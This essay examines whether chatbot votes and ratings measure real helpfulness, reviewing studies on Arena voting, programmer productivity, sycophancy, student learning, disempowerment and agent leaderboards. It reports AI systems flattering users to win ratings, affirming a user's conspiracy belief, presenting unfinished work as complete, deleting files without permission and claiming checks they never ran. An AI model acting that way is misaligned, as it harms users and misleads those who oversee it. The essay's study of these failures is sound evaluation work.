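Arena's founders reported much better agreement in 2024. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled 160 battles in which GPT-4 Turbo faced one of two weaker models. They had Berkeley graduate students judge the same answers, looking up facts where necessary. These experts agreed with the voters 72% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the difference to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

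This evidence also comes from an interested party, and the comparisons were easy. If a voter and an expert each pick the stronger model 80% of the time, for unrelated reasons, they will still agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of battles. Leading models are now closer in quality and their mistakes are subtler, so agreement is probably lower than in 2024, though it is unlikely to be as low as Surge's figure suggests. Outside experts could settle this fairly cheaply by judging a few hundred randomly drawn battles without seeing how people had voted.

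Better tools for checking answers might help voters. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write criticisms of code, and it caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. A site could show voters such criticisms before they vote to learn what they prefer once the mistakes have been pointed out, though voters might also start deferring to the critic.

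### Voting before using the answer

Some mistakes become obvious as soon as someone tries the advice, but people usually vote before trying it. The best evidence on whether preferred answers help people comes from experiments that record both which answers people prefer and how well they do with them.

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had 243 programmers solve coding problems, either alone or with help from one of seven language models. Some got suggestions as they typed, and others could ask a chatbot questions. The researchers measured productivity by how many problems each person solved and how quickly. They treated how often people accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat as signs of preference. Models with better benchmark scores generally made programmers more productive, though not in proportion to their scores. The signs of preference didn't correlate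 with productivity.

Programmers can accept a suggestion without effort and lose time only later, when they have to debug a bad one. However, each programmer used only one model, so nobody compared two answers as an Arena voter does. The comparison of preference with productivity also covers only seven models, all now outdated.

People can misjudge a tool even after using it for weeks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues, describes a trial run in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. They expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Most of the developers kept using the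 AI editor from the trial afterwards, perhaps because it made the work less tiring.

METR reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with newer AI tools than without AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Many developers were leaving out tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made the measured saving too small. The developers liked AI tools before the tools saved them time, so their preference was a poor guide to speed in 2025, even if it looks more reasonable now.

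Asking people what they want may work no better. For *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who handle email at work to choose which of two invented emails they would rather have AI help with. The emails differed in urgency, in the effort of writing a reply, in the sender's importance and in whether they were routine. Across 750 choices, people's wish for help correlated with effort (0.60) but not with urgency. Yet when participants ranked the four features afterwards, they put urgency first. In their final written reflections, 66% mentioned urgency, although it had come up in only 20% of the reasons they gave for individual choices.

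Lai and colleagues then predicted the choices with simple weighted rules. Weights based on what participants said mattered to them predicted 57.7% of choices, equal weights predicted 58.9%, and weights based on participants' behaviour predicted 61.3%. The behavioural weights did 3.6 points better than the stated ones, or 27 choices out of 750, but they had an advantage because they were derived from people's choices.

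Urgency and effort were almost tied, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, so the researchers overstate the result when they call it a complete inversion of preferences. With only 16 different emails, a correlation of zero is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Nobody in the study received a draft, so it can't show whether people asked for help where it would have done the most good. The study is mainly a reason not to replace votes with surveys, because people's choices may be a poor guide to what helps them, but their explanations of those choices seem even less reliable.

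### Answers that do harm later

Flattery is a clear example of something people like that can hurt them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested its effects on 1,604 people. In one experiment, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where other people had judged them to be in the wrong, then read either a flattering reply or a more critical one. In another, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to flatter them or not.

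People who got the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the version that made reconciliation less likely.

Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, the flattery must have caused the difference. This is stronger evidence than the modest preference for agreement in collections of votes. But the researchers measured intentions within minutes of the conversation, and participants who didn't intend to apologise may still have done so later. Some participants with real conflicts may also have been in the right.

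An answer that does exactly what the user asked can also harm them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey got different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students who could use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI. On a later exam without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it, but didn't think they had done worse. A second version of the chatbot, which gave hints prepared by teachers instead of full answers, largely avoided this harm. Ratings collected at the end of a practice session could not have recorded the harm, because it appeared in the later exam.

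In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of everyday use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), mostly from Anthropic, looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential". These are conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values. In some cases, Claude affirmed a user's belief that they were the target of an elaborate conspiracy. In others, it wrote dozens of messages for a user to send to a romantic partner, and the user seemed to send them word for word.

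The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using Claude models to classify them so that nobody had to read users' chats. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. There was also some evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had acted in ways they seemed to regret. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and later said things like "it wasn't me".

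In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline, for all three kinds of harm. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, ratings fell below the baseline when users had already acted against their values, so users did mark Claude down once they saw the result. But ratings stayed high when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it. Asking users to rate conversations later would therefore reveal some of the harm, but would miss harm to people who never find out that they were misled.

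Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On invented prompts, it sometimes preferred the answer with more potential for harm. Severe cases are too rare to have much influence on a reward model trained on all kinds of conversation. But moderate and severe cases together make up 8% of relationship conversations, which could easily affect what the model learns about personal advice.

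Besides the usual bias in who leaves feedback, the ratings may be skewed by topic. Risky conversations are concentrated in personal topics, and personal conversations may get more thumbs-up than debugging sessions whatever the chatbot writes, because failed code annoys people. The classifier's labels were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but this is a weak test of accuracy because there are only four levels, from none to severe. A classifier that labelled every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human label in all but the severe cases.

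The study also can't show that flattery or dependence caused the high ratings. A user in distress may rate a reply highly because it is patient, and only tolerate the flattery or the encouragement to depend on the model. OpenAI's experience with the flattering GPT-4o update makes the worry more concrete, but only an experiment that varies one thing at a time, like the one by Cheng and colleagues, can separate these causes.

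### Measuring results instead

If votes can't show whether an answer worked, a developer can try to measure the result. This is easiest with agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The developer can record the files and error messages agents produce, and the corrections users make.

In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for agents that doesn't use pairwise votes. Each session gets a randomly chosen model, and Arena compares what happens. The original version used five signals:

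- whether the user finally marked the task as a success or a failure
- whether the user praised the work more than they complained about it
- whether the agent's fix satisfied the user after a correction
- how many commands the agent needed to recover from an error of its own
- whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

A model's score on a signal is its average result minus the average over all models, with each model weighted equally. If users confirm success on 60% of one model's tasks and the average is 52%, the model's score is +8 points. Because models are assigned at random, a model can't score well just by getting easy tasks or cheerful users.

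Random assignment can't correct for uneven feedback, though, which also distorts thumbs ratings in chat products. Suppose two models each complete 70 of 100 tasks, and half of the satisfied users click "approve". Of the 30 dissatisfied users, only 3 click "disapprove" with the first model, but 15 do with the second. The first model's confirmed success rate is then 35 out of 38, or 92%, and the second's is 35 out of 50, or 70%, although they did equally well. An agent that disguises its failures would benefit in the same way.

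The user's approval is also a judgement, but a better-informed one than a vote on text, because the user has usually seen the program run or opened the document. The error signals don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they measure helpfulness less directly, since an agent can recover from every error and still build the wrong thing.

Completing tasks and pleasing users can give quite different rankings. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) combines four signals from over a million coding sessions and also ranks models on task completion alone. These are some of the results from 22 November:

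| Model, at its highest setting | Overall index | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 | 1,334 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,329 | 1,346 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,313 | 1,277 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,279 | 1,298 |

Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 107 points overall but by only 4 on task completion, where Sonnet 5.5 is slightly ahead of both. Differences of a few points on task completion could easily be chance. Fable's overall lead must come almost entirely from the other three signals: praise, response to corrections and reliability with commands. If the index is a plain average of the four, Fable leads Opus by an average of about 141 points on those three. Some of that may be worth paying for, since an agent that takes correction well saves its user time. But the median coding task costs $33.11 with Fable and $8.38 with Sonnet, so a buyer who cares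 only about finished tasks would pay much more for no clear benefit by choosing Fable for its overall score.

GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher overall index than the earlier GPT-6 Astra but a lower score for task completion. A company that looked only at the index would call the newer model an improvement, but users whose tasks fail more often might disagree.

Agents can also do things their users never notice. Arena describes agents that present partly finished work as complete, which it calls bluffing. Bluffing is rarer than openly leaving something out, but worse for the user, who may press "approve" in the belief that the work is done. Arena also found that when agents push back against a user, they tend to sound firm and then give in, so a confident objection isn't good evidence that the agent has a reason for it.

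In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index for such behaviour, based on 90,000 real sessions with 27 models. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or said they had run checks that they hadn't. Checking records of what the agent did can expose a false claim about a test in seconds, whereas the user might not find out until the program fails months later. Unauthorised deletions are harder to identify, because whether a deletion was authorised depends on what the user meant by a request such as "clean up this folder".

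### The case for keeping votes

Many requests have no right answer and no measurable result. In 24% of the battles that Arena sampled from its text site, neither answer contained any claim that its agents could check on the web. For a birthday poem or a cat's name, whether the user likes the answer is most of what can be measured. Even when a question is factual, the user knows why they asked it. An accurate lecture on starch would be a poor answer for someone with guests arriving in half an hour. Arena leaves three quarters of the weight in its combined ranking on votes, partly because accuracy alone doesn't show whether an answer dealt with what the user asked.

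Measuring results also requires someone to decide what counts as a good result. A company could judge a writing assistant by how fast people finish their letters, how many letters get a reply, or how well people write a year later without help. These measures would favour different assistants. Choosing among them is no more neutral than a vote, and fewer people make the choice.

A developer's justification for setting a vote aside depends on what was wrong with the vote. Correcting a vote is easiest to defend when it rested on a factual error. The cook wants good rice and would probably switch to the short answer after learning about starch. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. A developer who penalises false claims can reasonably say that this serves people's informed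 preferences. Critics such as the economist Robert Sugden reply that people may have no settled preference behind their choices, in which case the developer is supplying one rather than uncovering it. That objection is weak in the rice example but much stronger when the question is how blunt a chatbot should be about someone's novel.

Flattery and dependence are harder cases, because the user may know all the facts. A grieving person can understand that a chatbot is being kind and still want kindness. Sharma and colleagues accept that their results might reflect a robust human desire to defer, and they don't treat deferring or losing a skill as harmful in itself. Someone with GPS who can no longer navigate by the stars, for example, has lost nothing that matters to them. Sharma and colleagues also warn that an AI that replaces the user's value judgements with its own can disempower the user,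 even when this is meant to help. A developer who trains a chatbot to resist what users want, for the users' own good, risks disempowering people on a much larger scale.

A less intrusive option is to ask the same users again. A company could show a random sample of people their conversation a few weeks later, ask whether they would still choose the same answer, and train on the new choice where it differs. This would help with advice people come to regret following, such as advice to send a message they wish they hadn't sent. It wouldn't help people who still believe a false answer, and it would represent only those who reply.

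Harm to other people is a separate reason to overrule a user's vote or give it less weight. It is in some ways a simpler reason, because the developer doesn't have to claim to know the user's interests better than the user does. For example, when a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise after a quarrel with a friend, the friend is worse off and had no vote on the answer.
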